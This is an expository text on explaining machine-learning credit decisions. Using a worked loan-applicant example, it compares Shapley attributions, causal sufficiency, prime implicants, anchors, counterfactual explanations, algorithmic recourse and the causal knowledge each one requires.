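Symmetric causal values are the safest of these for explaining how customers' circumstances lead to the model's predictions, provided they are reported with their direct and indirect parts. They need little causal knowledge, and wrongly including a very weak arrow hardly changes them. Asymmetric values make sense if the order of events is certain and the question is where a chain of effects began. If the features also interact strongly, DAG-SHAP is an alternative. A company that wants to know why customers actually leave needs do-Shapley values, because an accurate model of who leaves can rely on features that don't cause customers to leave.

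The counterfactual version is best for explaining why this particular applicant was refused, because only it uses her deposit. But anyone with the equations to compute it can also tell her directly that an income above 85,000 would have been enough.

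## Stating what guarantees an outcome: Beckers's sufficient explanations

The applicant's savings and income together guaranteed her refusal. Her savings alone did not, because the bank lends to people with savings of 25,000 if they earn more than 100,000. Yet the marginal Shapley values were 0 for her income and −22 percentage points for her savings, which makes it look as if her savings alone were to blame. An attribution score does not show which facts are enough for an outcome, or under what conditions.

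Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, show how this information gets lost. For a yes-or-no decision, v(S) is the probability of the decision when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others vary. It therefore measures how close the facts in S come to being enough. The marginal version gives these figures for the refusal:

| Known features | Probability of refusal |
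|---|---|
| None | 78% |
| Income of 75,000 | 76% |
| Savings of 25,000 | 98% |
| Both | 100% |

Income lowers the probability by about 2 points if it comes first and raises it by about 2 if it comes second. Its score is therefore zero, even though the outcome is not guaranteed without it.

Watson and colleagues propose an alternative, LENS, which searches for the smallest sets of features that preserve the prediction with a chosen probability, such as 90%. On credit and spam data, LENS's sets of one to nine features were more likely to preserve the prediction than the same number of SHAP's top features. LENS was almost certain to do better, because it selects its sets by this measure. Still, the gap shows that the features with the highest scores are not always the best combination.

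Beckers's sufficient explanations state conditions under which an action guarantees an outcome in the world, rather than just making it highly probable. He assumes that the causal model is fully known, has no randomness, and agrees with the prediction model on every case that can occur. Each feature must either get its value directly from an outside cause, as income and the deposit do, or be fully determined by other features, as savings are. He acknowledges that such causal models are very hard to obtain and presents his work as a conceptual analysis, not a practical method.

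### Weak sufficiency and the probability of sufficiency

The facts X = x are *weakly sufficient* for the outcome Y = y if setting X to x, and intervening on nothing else, always produces y:

Y[do(X = x), u] = y for every context u

A context is one combination of values for the outside causes. In the loan example, it is one customer's income and deposit. The expression on the left is the value of Y in that context after the intervention.

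Savings of 45,001 are weakly sufficient for the loan because they make the score equal to income + 5, which is above zero whenever income is not negative. An income of 50,000 and an initial deposit of 25,000 are also weakly sufficient, because they produce savings of 40,000 and a score of 25,000.

Beckers imagines telling an applicant with this income and deposit that the two figures are enough to get the loan. The applicant concludes that such high savings are unnecessary and spends 20,000. The score falls to 50,000 + 100,000 − 225,000 = −75,000, and the bank refuses the loan. The applicant has good reason to be upset, because the explanation did not mention that it depended on the savings.

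Weak sufficiency is the all-or-nothing version of Pearl's *probability of sufficiency*, the probability that setting X to x would have produced y, given that X had another value and the outcome was different. Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, use this probability to score features. In their example, a lending algorithm rejects a woman called Maeve, and the purpose of her loan gets a score of 28%, meaning that the algorithm would have approved her with a probability of 28% if the purpose had been furniture. They assume that the user knows the causal graph but not the equations, so in general they can only calculate bounds on the scores.

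Beckers is only partly right to place Watson and colleagues in the same group. Their measure is an ordinary conditional probability, which matches Pearl's measure only if the samples come from a suitable causal model.

### Direct sufficiency and prime implicants

The facts X = x are *directly sufficient* for Y = y if they produce y whatever happens to the other variables:

Y[do(X = x, C = c), u] = y for every context u and every c

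Here C contains all the variables except X and Y. Savings of 45,001 pass this test. The income of 50,000 and deposit of 25,000 fail it, because C includes savings, which someone could set to 20,000.

Researchers who use logic to explain classifiers had already worked with this idea. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, define a *prime-implicant explanation* as a set of a person's feature values that fixes the decision whatever the other features are, and from which one cannot drop anything. One of their classifiers decides on university admission from four yes/no features. A student with work experience, good grades, a pass in the entrance exam and no earlier application gets in, and there are three such explanations:

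- work experience and good grades
- work experience, the exam and no earlier application
- good grades, the exam and no earlier application

Adnan Darwiche and Auguste Hirth, in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020), call each of these a "sufficient reason" and the whole list, joined by "or", the complete reason for the decision. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, note that sufficient reasons are also called "abductive explanations".

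Anyone can check a prime implicant by running the prediction model, without knowing how the features affect one another. But a prime implicant guarantees only the model's output, not necessarily the outcome in the world. If a model grants a loan to everyone with a safety deposit box, having the box is a prime implicant of that model, although it is not even weakly sufficient in the causal model. Beckers treats prime implicants as a form of direct sufficiency, but this is correct only if they come from the causal model's equation for the outcome.

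Direct sufficiency would have protected the applicant who spent 20,000, but it rules out many useful explanations. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, shows that a directly sufficient set without redundant parts can contain only direct causes of the outcome. The initial deposit therefore cannot appear in such a set, even though it affects the loan through savings.

### Anchors as observed regularities

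Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, relax the guarantee to a high probability. An *anchor* is a rule that is true of the person x and satisfies

P( f(z) = f(x) given that z satisfies the rule ) ≥ τ

where z is a randomly drawn case and τ is a threshold, which they set at 0.95. For a model that predicted whether loans on the Lending Club website would turn out badly, a credit score of 649 or less was an anchor for "bad loan". With scores between 649 and 699, an anchor for "good loan" also specified the amount, between $5,400 and $10,000. In their user study, people predicted a model's behaviour on new cases more accurately and with less effort from anchors than from linear explanations.

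Anchors are observational by definition, because they concern cases that happen to satisfy the rule. Beckers's example is the safety deposit box, since everyone who has one gets a loan. Savings of 35,000 are a milder example. They are an anchor at a 90% threshold because 94% of people with that amount get the loan, but only 69% would get it if an intervention gave everyone that amount.

For tabular data, though, Ribeiro and colleagues generate cases by fixing the values in the rule and sampling the rest of the row. This intervenes on the form, as marginal SHAP does, and would give 69%. So the definition and the sampling can give different results, as they do for Kernel SHAP.

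### Strong sufficiency and the variables to leave alone

Beckers keeps income and the deposit as a possible explanation but adds a list of variables that nobody may interfere with. The facts X = x are *strongly sufficient* for Y = y along a set of variables N if N contains Y and the facts are directly sufficient for the values of everything in N:

N[do(X = x, C = c), u] = n for every context u and every c

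C now contains only the variables outside both X and N, and the values n include Y = y. The facts and N together form a *sufficient explanation*, and the variables in N are *safeguarded*.

When the income is 50,000 and the deposit is 25,000, N consists of savings and the loan decision. These two facts fix savings at 40,000 and the decision at yes, whatever happens to the box, the only other variable. The bank could tell the applicant, "Your income and deposit guarantee the loan as long as nothing interferes with your savings." The applicant would then know that spending 20,000 would void the guarantee.

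| Kind of sufficiency for the loan | Savings of 45,001 | Income of 50,000 and deposit of 25,000 | Safety deposit box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed regularity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak | Yes | Yes | No |
| Strong | Yes | Yes, with savings safeguarded | No |
| Direct | Yes | No | No |

The formal definition includes the outcome in N, but in his examples Beckers lists only the variables in between. The examples below do the same.

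X must determine everything in N, because N carries the influence of X to the outcome. "An income of 50,000 is enough if nothing interferes with your savings" is therefore not a sufficient explanation, because savings depend on the deposit as well as on income.

Safeguarding a variable also differs from holding it fixed, which is itself an intervention. If the applicant's income rises to 60,000, safeguarded savings rise to 43,000, whereas savings held fixed stay at 40,000. The savings equation already accounts for ordinary spending, so only spending beyond that is an intervention. An applicant who does not know how much spending the equation includes may not know what she has to avoid.

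*Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* (2024) strengthens weak sufficiency differently, by also requiring that the actual situation lie in a region where the remaining variables make no difference to the outcome. This requirement excludes misleading cases, which Beckers keeps with a warning.

### Reducing an explanation to what it needs

A sufficient explanation can contain useless parts, such as a fact about the box. To exclude them, Beckers compares explanations of the same outcome. One explanation *dominates* another if the second includes all the facts and safeguarded variables of the first. An explanation is *good* if its facts are true in the case at hand and no other explanation with true facts dominates it.

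There are exactly two good explanations of the refused applicant's outcome:

- She has an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000. Nothing needs safeguarding.
- She has an income of 75,000 and made an initial deposit of 2,500. Savings are safeguarded.

Neither explanation dominates the other, because each contains a fact that the other lacks. Given her income and savings, the bank will refuse her whatever else she does, including renting a box. The explanation with the deposit goes further back in the causal chain, but it doesn't guarantee a refusal if something else changes her savings. If a relative gave her 6,000, her income and deposit would stay the same, but the gift would be an intervention on her savings and the bank would grant the loan.

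In one of his proofs, Beckers mentions a simple way to reach a good explanation, which is to start with any sufficient explanation whose facts are true and keep removing parts until nothing more can go. For the refusal, one could start with all four facts and no safeguarded variables:

1. Drop the fact that she has no box. The other three facts still guarantee a refusal, so it can go.
2. Drop the deposit. Income and savings still guarantee a refusal, so it can go too.
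3. Try to drop her income. Someone with savings of 25,000 and an income of 110,000 would get the loan, so income has to stay.
4. Try to drop her savings. Someone with an income of 75,000 and savings of 31,000 would get the loan, so savings have to stay.

The result depends on the starting point. If one starts with income and the deposit as facts and safeguards both savings and the box, one can drop only the box, which leads to the other good explanation.

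Removing one item at a time is enough to eliminate everything unnecessary from an explanation. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) notes that if an ordinary sufficient reason is longer than necessary, there is always a single feature that one can drop. The same is true of Beckers's explanations, provided one tries every remaining item again before stopping, because a safeguarded variable may become removable only after a variable that depends on it has been removed.

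### When a guarantee is long or does not exist

A guarantee must hold in every context, so even a little randomness can break it. Suppose customers' savings also depend on unpredictable expenses. Income and the deposit then no longer determine savings, so the explanation that safeguards savings no longer holds. The explanation that uses income and savings still holds because the bank's formula is deterministic. But if a loan officer reversed one decision in a hundred at random, no set of facts would guarantee the decision. Beckers leaves probabilistic versions of his definitions to future work.

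Even without randomness, a guarantee can be too long to be helpful. Shih and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the party of members of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. The decision for one Republican had 30 prime-implicant explanations, and the two shortest listed nine votes each. Across all the classifier's decisions, the explanations contained between 9 and 13 votes. A detailed causal model can also lengthen the list of safeguarded variables. If the loan model included the monthly transfer from income to savings, the explanation with the deposit would have to safeguard both the transfer and the savings.

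An explanation that cites fewer facts can need higher values to guarantee the outcome. Someone with no income needs savings of at least 45,001 to be guaranteed a loan, but for someone with an income of 75,000, savings of 30,001 are enough. Adding income to the explanation therefore lowers the required savings by 15,000.

Beckers's explanations also give exact values, although in this case any higher amount would suffice. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) describes *general sufficient reasons*, which use weaker conditions, such as "savings of at least 45,001", and convey more information about the decision.

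Another problem arises when a customer has not yet filled in the whole form. *ReasonX* (2026) points out that sufficient reasons are defined only for complete cases, since different ways of filling the gaps may lead to different predictions. Beckers's general definition doesn't require a complete case, so a bank can promise a loan to anyone with savings of 45,001 without knowing anything else about them. However, a *good* explanation in his sense requires an actual case.

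### The cost of finding a guarantee

Verifying direct sufficiency by brute force requires trying every setting of the remaining features, and 20 yes/no features have more than a million settings. There are also many possible explanations to try, because each feature can be a stated fact, a safeguarded variable or neither. The four features in the loan example allow 81 combinations, and 20 features allow about 3.5 billion.

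The form of the model can make a guarantee much easier to check. More income and more savings always raise the bank's score, so to check that a loan is guaranteed, one only needs to try the lowest possible values of whatever is left open. Without such a shortcut, the problem is *NP-hard*, which means that an efficient method for it would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found one. *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (2023) explains why even finding a single sufficient reason is this hard. If a model always gives the same output, no facts are needed to guarantee it. An efficient method for finding sufficient reasons could therefore also be used to tell whether any logical formula is always true, which is known to be a hard problem.

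Decision trees are an exception. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* notes that checking a proposed reason takes time proportional to the size of the tree, so one can quickly remove features until every remaining one is needed. Finding the shortest reason is much harder, even for a tree, but Darwiche and Ji provide an algorithm that appeared quite efficient in their experiments.

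Shih and colleagues make the search easier by first converting the classifier into a decision diagram, a compact chart of yes/no questions. On four datasets with 15 to 22 features, computing a decision's explanations from the diagram took about 0.02 seconds. The conversion takes exponentially long in the worst case.

*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that, for neural networks, even finding a sufficient reason within a factor of roughly √n of the shortest length is NP-hard, where n is the number of features. For an image with 10,000 pixels, that factor is about 100. If the prediction has to stay the same under every allowed change to the other features, the problem belongs to a class that most researchers believe is harder still. The paper proposes training networks to produce a concise sufficient reason along with each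 prediction. This avoids a separate search, but a network can learn to give reasons that are not sufficient, so someone still has to check them.

Another compromise would be to accept any explanation that can't be shortened, and to test it only against a sample of real data. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) shows that this is also NP-hard for neural networks and for ensembles of decision trees. It is hard because an extra fact can make an outcome less likely once the guarantee becomes a probability. In the loan example, adding the applicant's income lowered the probability of refusal from 78% to 76%. A search that removes one fact at a time can therefore stop too early, because removing several facts together may work even when removing any one of them does not.

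These results also apply to Beckers's explanations. Weak, strong and direct sufficiency coincide under Independence, where no feature causes another, so a general method for finding his good explanations would also find prime implicants.

The worst case need not be a problem for a bank that uses a simple formula with a few inputs. For larger problems, Watson and colleagues recommend describing cases at a higher level. In their spam experiment, they divided each email into about ten parts, such as the sender, the subject line and the first sentence, and searched for sufficient sets of these parts instead of individual words. They see the limit on the number of features as an advantage, because people struggle to use an explanation that lists many causes, even if a computer can find it.

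## Advising how to change an outcome: counterfactual explanations and recourse

The applicant knows that an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 guaranteed her refusal, but not how much more of either she would have needed. A *counterfactual explanation* states which features would have had to differ, and how, for the outcome to differ. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell introduced the idea to XAI in 2017. Their method looks for the smallest change to a person's inputs that flips the model's decision. Karimi and colleagues write the search as

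x* = the x that minimises dist(x, x_F), subject to h(x) ≠ h(x_F)

where x_F is the applicant's actual form, h is the bank's yes-or-no rule and dist measures the distance between two forms. One can also exclude implausible forms, such as combinations of values that hardly any customer has.

Finding the smallest change requires a common scale for income and savings, such as standard deviations, which here are 20,000 for income and 10,000 for savings. If only the income field changes, it must exceed 100,000, a change of 1.25 standard deviations. If only the savings field changes, it must exceed 30,000, a change of 0.5 standard deviations. When distance is the sum of the changes, the nearest successful form changes only savings. When it is the straight-line distance, the nearest successful form changes both fields, to just above 78,450 for income and 29,310 for savings. The explanation the applicant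 receives therefore depends on the bank's choice of distance as well as its lending formula.

Searching for a counterfactual only requires running the model. Wachter and colleagues point out that their counterfactuals require no knowledge of the causal structure of the world. Karimi and colleagues reply that "contrastive" would be a better name than "counterfactual", because the method compares two inputs without accounting for how a person would get from one to the other.

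### Three readings of a higher income

Beckers shows that "if your income had been higher, you would have got the loan" can mean three things:

- Her income changes and everything else stays at its actual value. Her savings remain at 25,000, so her income must exceed 100,000. Beckers calls this *direct counterfactual dependence*, and it is the reading that Wachter's method uses.
- Her income changes and nobody touches anything else. Her savings then rise by three tenths of the increase, so an income above 85,000 is enough. This is *standard counterfactual dependence*.
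- Her income changes, a chosen set of variables stays at its actual values, and the rest respond. The chosen set is the *witness*, W.

The third reading includes the other two, since the witness can contain all the other variables or none. (Beckers gives the two incomes as exactly 100,000 and 85,000. Both make the score exactly zero, and the bank requires more than that.)

The right reading depends on what the applicant would do with the money. If she would spend all of a pay rise, her savings would stay at 25,000 and she would need a salary above 100,000. If she kept her saving habits, a salary of 85,001 would be enough. Beckers proves that the three readings always agree under Independence, where no feature causes another.

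### Stating the conditions

The figure of 85,000 is more encouraging, but it can mislead her. Suppose she hears it and finds a job that pays 86,000. Her savings grow to 28,300 and her score rises to 2,500. She believes her income is now high enough by itself, so she spends 1,000 of her savings. Her score drops to −2,500 and the bank refuses her again.

Beckers prevents this by building a counterfactual explanation out of two sufficient explanations that share the same witness W and the same safeguarded variables N:

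- X = x and W = w guarantee the actual outcome, provided nobody interferes with N.
- X = x′ and W = w guarantee a different outcome, under the same condition.

For the applicant, X is her income, x is 75,000 and x′ is any figure above 85,000. W is her initial deposit of 2,500, and N contains her savings. The bank could tell her, "With your initial deposit, an income above 85,000 would have got you the loan, as long as nothing interfered with your savings."

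The deposit has to keep its actual value, which requires nothing more from her because she made it years ago. Because her savings are safeguarded, they can still grow with her income.

As with sufficient explanations, a counterfactual explanation is good if no other one makes do with only some of its parts. Four good ones change a single feature:

| What would have had to differ | Witness | Safeguarded |
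|---|---|---|
| Income above 100,000 | Savings of 25,000 | Nothing |
| Income above 85,000 | Deposit of 2,500 | Savings |
| Savings above 30,000 | Income of 75,000 | Nothing |
| Initial deposit above 7,500 | Income of 75,000 | Savings |

The last row is correct but useless as advice, since she cannot change a deposit she has already made.

Beckers's second theorem connects these explanations to Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of actual causation, which is meant to capture when a particular event brought about a particular outcome. In the latest version, which Halpern calls the modified definition, an outcome depends on X = x rather than X = x′ if changing X to x′ while holding some set of variables, called the witness, at their actual values changes the outcome, and no smaller part of X is enough. Beckers proves that these conditions hold exactly when some W and N make the change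 a good counterfactual explanation.

The proof constructs W and N from a change that flips the outcome, such as an income of 86,000 with no witness. It adds the actual values of all the other variables whose causes lie outside the model (here, the deposit) and safeguards everything else (the savings and the safety deposit box). Income and deposit together determine all the other variables, so both the refusal and the loan are now guaranteed. The last step removes whatever is unnecessary, in this case the box. The converse is simpler, because a guarantee that holds for every customer also holds for this one. So Beckers's definition accepts the same changes as Halpern's and adds the conditions under which each change works.

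As stated, though, the theorem has a small gap. Consider an explanation that changes the applicant's earnings to 76,000 and savings to 31,000. Because it changes both features, it needs no witness and no safeguarding, so no other explanation dominates it and it counts as good. But it doesn't meet Halpern's definition, because the higher savings would have been enough by themselves. The equivalence holds if a good explanation must also change as few features as possible, which the proof seems to assume.

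### Why a ranking of features is not advice

The marginal Shapley values for the refusal were 0 for income and −22 percentage points for savings. An applicant who used them as advice would not look for a better-paid job, although one that paid 86,000 would get her the loan. She would try to save more, but she could not work out from the −22 how much more she needed. Shapley values compare her with the average customer, but the change she needs depends on how far she is from the bank's threshold.

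Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, measured how often the top-ranked features can change a prediction. They used three public datasets on income and credit and explained 200 predictions at a time. For each prediction, they took the three features that SHAP or LIME ranked highest and looked for counterfactuals that changed only one of them. In the German credit data, which have 20 features, changing any one of the three altered the prediction in no more than half of the attempts, and often in fewer than 30%. Changing the other 17 features together almost always altered it.

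They also ran the test in reverse, fixing a top-ranked feature and letting all the others change. In two of the datasets, this hardly ever prevented a counterfactual, so the top feature was far from guaranteeing the prediction. The exception was the Lending Club data, where LIME's top feature was nearly always the lender's own loan grade, which summarises the borrower's risk. Changing that top feature was almost always enough to flip a prediction, but fixing the top feature blocked fewer than a fifth of the counterfactuals in the main version of the test.

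Comparing one feature with 17 is not quite fair, and part of the test makes single features look worse than they are. Mothilal and colleagues asked for up to eight different counterfactuals per person, while changing only a grade with seven levels can give at most six. But even changing the top three features together failed for some people. Higher-ranked features were still generally more likely to flip a prediction than lower-ranked ones, so the rankings had some value.

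Counting how often each feature changes across a varied set of counterfactuals also produces a ranking. In the German data, the two features that changed most often for 98% of people were the number of loans a person already had at the bank and the number of people they had to support. LIME had ranked these features 13th and 18th on average. The counts are not advice either, because few applicants could act on the second feature and a count leaves out the value that each feature would need. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) proves that such counts are the same as Shapley values under certain conditions on the counterfactuals.

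*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) brings SHAP closer to giving advice by comparing each person with their own counterfactuals instead of the whole population. If the applicant's only counterfactual is the form with savings of 30,001, the marginal values for her score are 0 for income and −25,005 for savings, which correctly identifies savings as the field that differs. On three public datasets, this approach did better than existing attribution methods when the counterfactuals came from simple techniques such as nearest neighbours. The scores do not include the direction of the change, so the paper adds it separately. A bank that has already computed the counterfactual could show it to her instead.

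### Causes that the nearest counterfactual leaves out

If the bank tells the applicant only that savings above 30,000 would have been enough, she may think her income had nothing to do with the refusal. Karimi (2026) cites Baron (2023) among critics who object that counterfactual methods without a causal basis lead to spurious correlations and incomplete explanations.

Whether a counterfactual is spurious depends on which system it describes. If changing some fields on the form and leaving the others alone flips the program's output, those fields are at least jointly a cause of the output by Woodward's interventionist standard, so the counterfactual is not spurious as a claim about the program. But if a model relies on the safety deposit box, "with a box, you would have got the loan" can be true of the model and false of the bank.

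Incompleteness is a problem even for someone who only wants to understand the model. Suppose a bank's model uses race and would have approved an applicant it refused if her race had been entered differently. If the distance measure counts a change of race as larger than any change in income or savings, the search will return a counterfactual about income or savings whenever one exists. The applicant will not learn that she has grounds for a complaint. Designers of recourse methods often exclude race because nobody can change it, so this can happen without bad intent. Race is even easier to miss if it matters only in combination with another feature.

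One response is to show people several different counterfactuals. DiCE, one of the two counterfactual methods that Mothilal and colleagues tested, rewards variety in the set it searches for. An important feature is then less likely to be missing, but it still can be. A more thorough response is to give people who want to contest the decision a list of every feature or combination of features that could have flipped it, and to give people who want to act a separate list of a few achievable changes. The first list may take a great deal of computation when there are many features. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) make a similar distinction in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*. They think that explanations for contesting a decision must reflect how the model actually made it, while advice should be selective and follow the causal process in the world.

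Karimi goes further and argues that the true causal model is both sufficient and necessary for accurate and complete answers to XAI's main questions, including why a decision would have been different. However, he defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches what the true causal model predicts, so much of his conclusion follows from the definition. Some correct advice requires much less causal knowledge. To tell the applicant that savings above 30,000 would be enough, the bank only needs to know its own formula and that savings do not affect income. It needs the savings equation only to calculate the threshold of 85,000.

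### Finding the cheapest action

*Algorithmic recourse* is advice to a person on what to do to obtain a better decision from a model. Karimi and colleagues think that it should come from a search over actions instead of a search over forms:

A* = the action A that minimises cost(A; x_F), subject to h(x′) ≠ h(x_F)

Here x′ stands for the person's features after the action and all its consequences. The action must also be feasible and, separately, x′ must be plausible. For example, many people have a higher credit score than the applicant, so a higher score is plausible, but she cannot set her score directly.

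To calculate x′, they use abduction, action and prediction. When each equation adds the background factors to a function of the known causes, the three steps reduce to a short rule. A feature that the person acts on takes its new value. Every other feature changes by the difference that its causes make:

xᵢ′ = xᵢ + fᵢ(new values of its causes) − fᵢ(old values of its causes)

If the applicant's income rises from 75,000 to 85,000, her savings rise by 0.3 × 10,000 = 3,000, from 25,000 to 28,000. Her deposit does not change, so it does not appear in the calculation.

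Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on a nearest counterfactual generally produces the expected features only if the features acted on don't affect others. In the loan example, ignoring these effects would make the applicant do more than necessary, but she would still get the loan. If she followed the advice to earn more than 100,000, her savings would grow to more than 32,500 and her score to more than 37,500, far above what she needs. In other cases, the advice can fail. In one of their examples, a team of rice growers is told that a higher field would improve their yield, but if the temperature drops by 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude, moving the field may not help.

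A test on German credit data compared the two kinds of advice for 50 people whom a model had classified as risky. Following the advice from nearest counterfactuals took on average 39% more effort when the model was a logistic regression and 65% more when it was a decision tree. One example is a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months. The nearest counterfactual amounted to waiting six years. The search over actions recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months.

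The search over actions was certain to find advice that takes no more effort, because it includes every feasible action that a nearest counterfactual could suggest. The percentages show that the reduction in effort can be large, but they rely on causal equations that Karimi and colleagues estimated by linear regression from the same kind of data. If those equations are wrong, the easier advice may not work. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) notes that methods assume different levels of causal knowledge, and some allow for an uncertain graph.

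The results also depend on how one measures cost. Karimi and colleagues divide each change by the feature's range and add up the results. In their simulated version of the loan example, earning 10,000 more had about half the cost of saving 5,000 more. The two changes have equal costs if one measures them in standard deviations, because each is half a standard deviation in the population used here. Neither measure accounts for how hard it is for this applicant to find a better job or spend less.

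The income she needs also depends on the type of action. If a relative gives her 2,000 and she keeps saving as before, the gift adds to what she saves from her income, and an income above 81,000 is enough. The standard intervention, do(savings = 27,000), starts with the same gift but fixes her savings at that level even if her income rises, so she would need more than 90,000. Karimi and colleagues call the first kind of action *additive* and provide a version of their rule for it. They want the analyst to decide which kind is realistic before starting the search.

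### Changing the prediction or the real outcome

The bank ultimately wants to know whether a customer will repay. Suppose the applicant borrows 6,000 from a friend for a week. Her savings rise to 31,000, her score rises to 5,000, and the bank grants the loan, but she is no more likely to repay it than before. König and colleagues call a favourable decision *acceptance* and a favourable change in the real outcome *improvement*. An action that brings acceptance without improvement is *gaming*.

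Their example is a hospital that admits visitors without a recent test only if a model classifies them as unlikely to have Covid. The model relies partly on symptoms, so a visitor who takes cough drops may get in but is just as infectious. Both nearest counterfactuals and the method of Karimi and colleagues could recommend the cough drops, because both aim only to change the model's output. To prevent this, one must know how the features affect the outcome that the model predicts, as well as how they affect each other. Do-Shapley values require the same additional knowledge.

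*Improvement-focused causal recourse* (ICR) uses this knowledge to calculate the probability that an action a leads to a good outcome:

γ(a) = P(Y = 1 after the action, given do(a) and the person's features before it)

It then selects the least demanding action for which γ(a) reaches a chosen level. Only causes of Y can raise this probability, so the search can exclude symptoms from the start.

With the full equations, one can calculate γ for the individual. With only the graph, and no hidden confounders, one has to use the average γ for people who share the features that the action cannot affect. For example, symptoms before a vaccination do not help to select this group, because the vaccination may change them. If a bank records only income and savings, the estimate for a pay rise is an average over all customers, because the rise affects both features.

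König and colleagues argue that good advice should have to lead to improvement rather than acceptance. A bank that guarantees loans to people who game its model commits itself to decisions it knows to be wrong. Without a guarantee, applicants may act on the advice and then find that the bank has changed its model. They also object to requiring both improvement and acceptance, because this would rule out useful and possibly easier actions when the current model does not detect the improvement. They propose making the model better at detecting it. They find that an ordinary accurate model is sufficient for advice based on group averages, but individual advice requires a model that also uses the person's features from before the action.

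The argument is convincing if the model serves a legitimate purpose and the bank knows what causes repayment. An applicant may still prefer the easiest way to get accepted, and König and colleagues concede that gaming may be justified against a model with a morally questionable task. In experiments on synthetic and partly synthetic data, ICR led to both improvement and acceptance but required more effort than the other methods, which produced almost no improvement where gaming was advantageous. These experiments gave ICR correct causal knowledge, which a real bank may not have.

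*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) examines what happens when many people follow the same advice. Their actions change the data on which the bank later retrains its model. The paper calls advice *performatively valid* if people who act on it still get the desired decision from the best possible model for the changed data.

The advice to get a safety deposit box can fail this test. Suppose a bank has no record of savings and lends to groups of customers of whom at least 90% repay. All of its 1,000 customers with a box have repaid, so it advises refused applicants to get one. Another 1,000 people do, but only 600 of them would repay. The repayment rate among people with a box falls from 100% to 80%, below the bank's threshold, so the retrained model rejects them all, including the 1,000 who were reliable before. Advice that made the new customers more likely to repay would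 reduce this problem, because an accurate model would be less likely to reject them.

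## Finding the causal model and allowing for its errors

The bank knows its own lending formula, but it doesn't already know the savings equation and has to find it. The causal Shapley values and the advice that an income above 85,000 would be enough both relied on that equation. If it is wrong, the applicant may change jobs to earn that much and still not get the loan.

### Experts, experiments and data

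Experts usually supply an ordering of the variables or a list of arrows, but they rarely know the coefficients. A loan officer can say that people save out of what they earn and that only rich customers rent boxes. Experts can also name a cause that nobody recorded. In Dillon and colleagues' renewal example, a salesperson might have named the customers' need for the product.

An experiment shows the direction of an effect and its average size. If an employer raised pay at randomly chosen branches and the staff there began to save more, that would show that income affects savings. But experiments can test few features, because many are expensive to change and some, like age, can't be changed at all.

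*Causal discovery* infers the graph from data. It often finds several graphs that fit the data equally well, which together form a *Markov equivalence class*. The same variables are independent of each other in all these graphs, given any set of other variables, but some arrows point in different directions (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026, *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*).

Once the graph is known, the last step is to estimate each variable's equation from its causes, for instance by regression. A regression of savings on income gives a coefficient of 0.3, and a regression of income on savings gives 1.2. Both coefficients describe the data correctly, but one needs the graph to know which is a causal effect.

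The explanations differ in how much of this they require:

| Explanation | Least causal knowledge it requires |
|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley values, nearest counterfactuals | None |
| Symmetric causal Shapley values | A rough ordering of the features |
| do-Shapley values | A graph that includes the real outcome, with no harmful hidden confounders |
| Average effect of an action on similar people | A graph with no hidden confounders |
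| Exact advice for one person | The equations for whatever the action affects |
| Sufficient explanations in Beckers's sense | All the equations, without randomness |
| What actually caused a particular outcome | The equations, including the steps in between |

An example of the last row comes from Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), whose *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* describes a bank that rejects all women outright and checks only men's credit. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. Her gender is the actual cause, since nobody looked at her credit. Another bank might check everyone's credit and then reject anyone who is a woman or has bad credit. Its decisions would be identical, so running the two banks' models on every possible form would not distinguish them. That requires knowing whether the credit check took place.

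Their own method scores how much each factor actually caused an outcome and requires a complete probabilistic causal model that can simulate counterfactuals. They point out that bounding the probability that one thing caused another requires only data and a causal graph.

### The loan score with the arrow reversed

Suppose the bank has the arrow between income and savings the wrong way round, and savings produce income. The equation would then be

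income = 32,400 + 1.2 × savings + other factors

where the other factors average zero, have a standard deviation of 16,000 and are independent of savings. This produces exactly the same table of incomes and savings as the original equations.

But the causal Shapley values change. Setting income to 75,000 no longer affects savings, so doing this first adds 15,000 to the average score, and setting savings to 25,000 then adds 10,000. Setting savings first raises the average income to 62,400 and adds 12,400 to the average score, and setting income then adds 12,600. Averaging over the two orders gives 13,800 for income and 11,200 for savings.

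| | Income affects savings | Savings affect income |
|---|---|---|
| Causal Shapley value of income | 26,250 | 13,800 |
| Causal Shapley value of savings | −1,250 | 11,200 |
| Income she needs, if she changes only that | Above 85,000 | Above 100,000 |
| Savings she needs, if she changes only those | Above 30,000 | Above about 29,032 |

Savings go from counting slightly against her to explaining almost half of her lead over the average customer. The advice changes too, because a job that pays 86,000 gets her the loan under the first graph but leaves her 14,000 points short under the second.

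More customer records would not help the bank choose between the two causal directions. Two jointly normal variables are completely described by two means, two standard deviations and a correlation, and a model with either direction can reproduce all five numbers. In both models, the part of the effect that the cause doesn't explain is also independent of the cause, so the records contain no evidence of the real direction.

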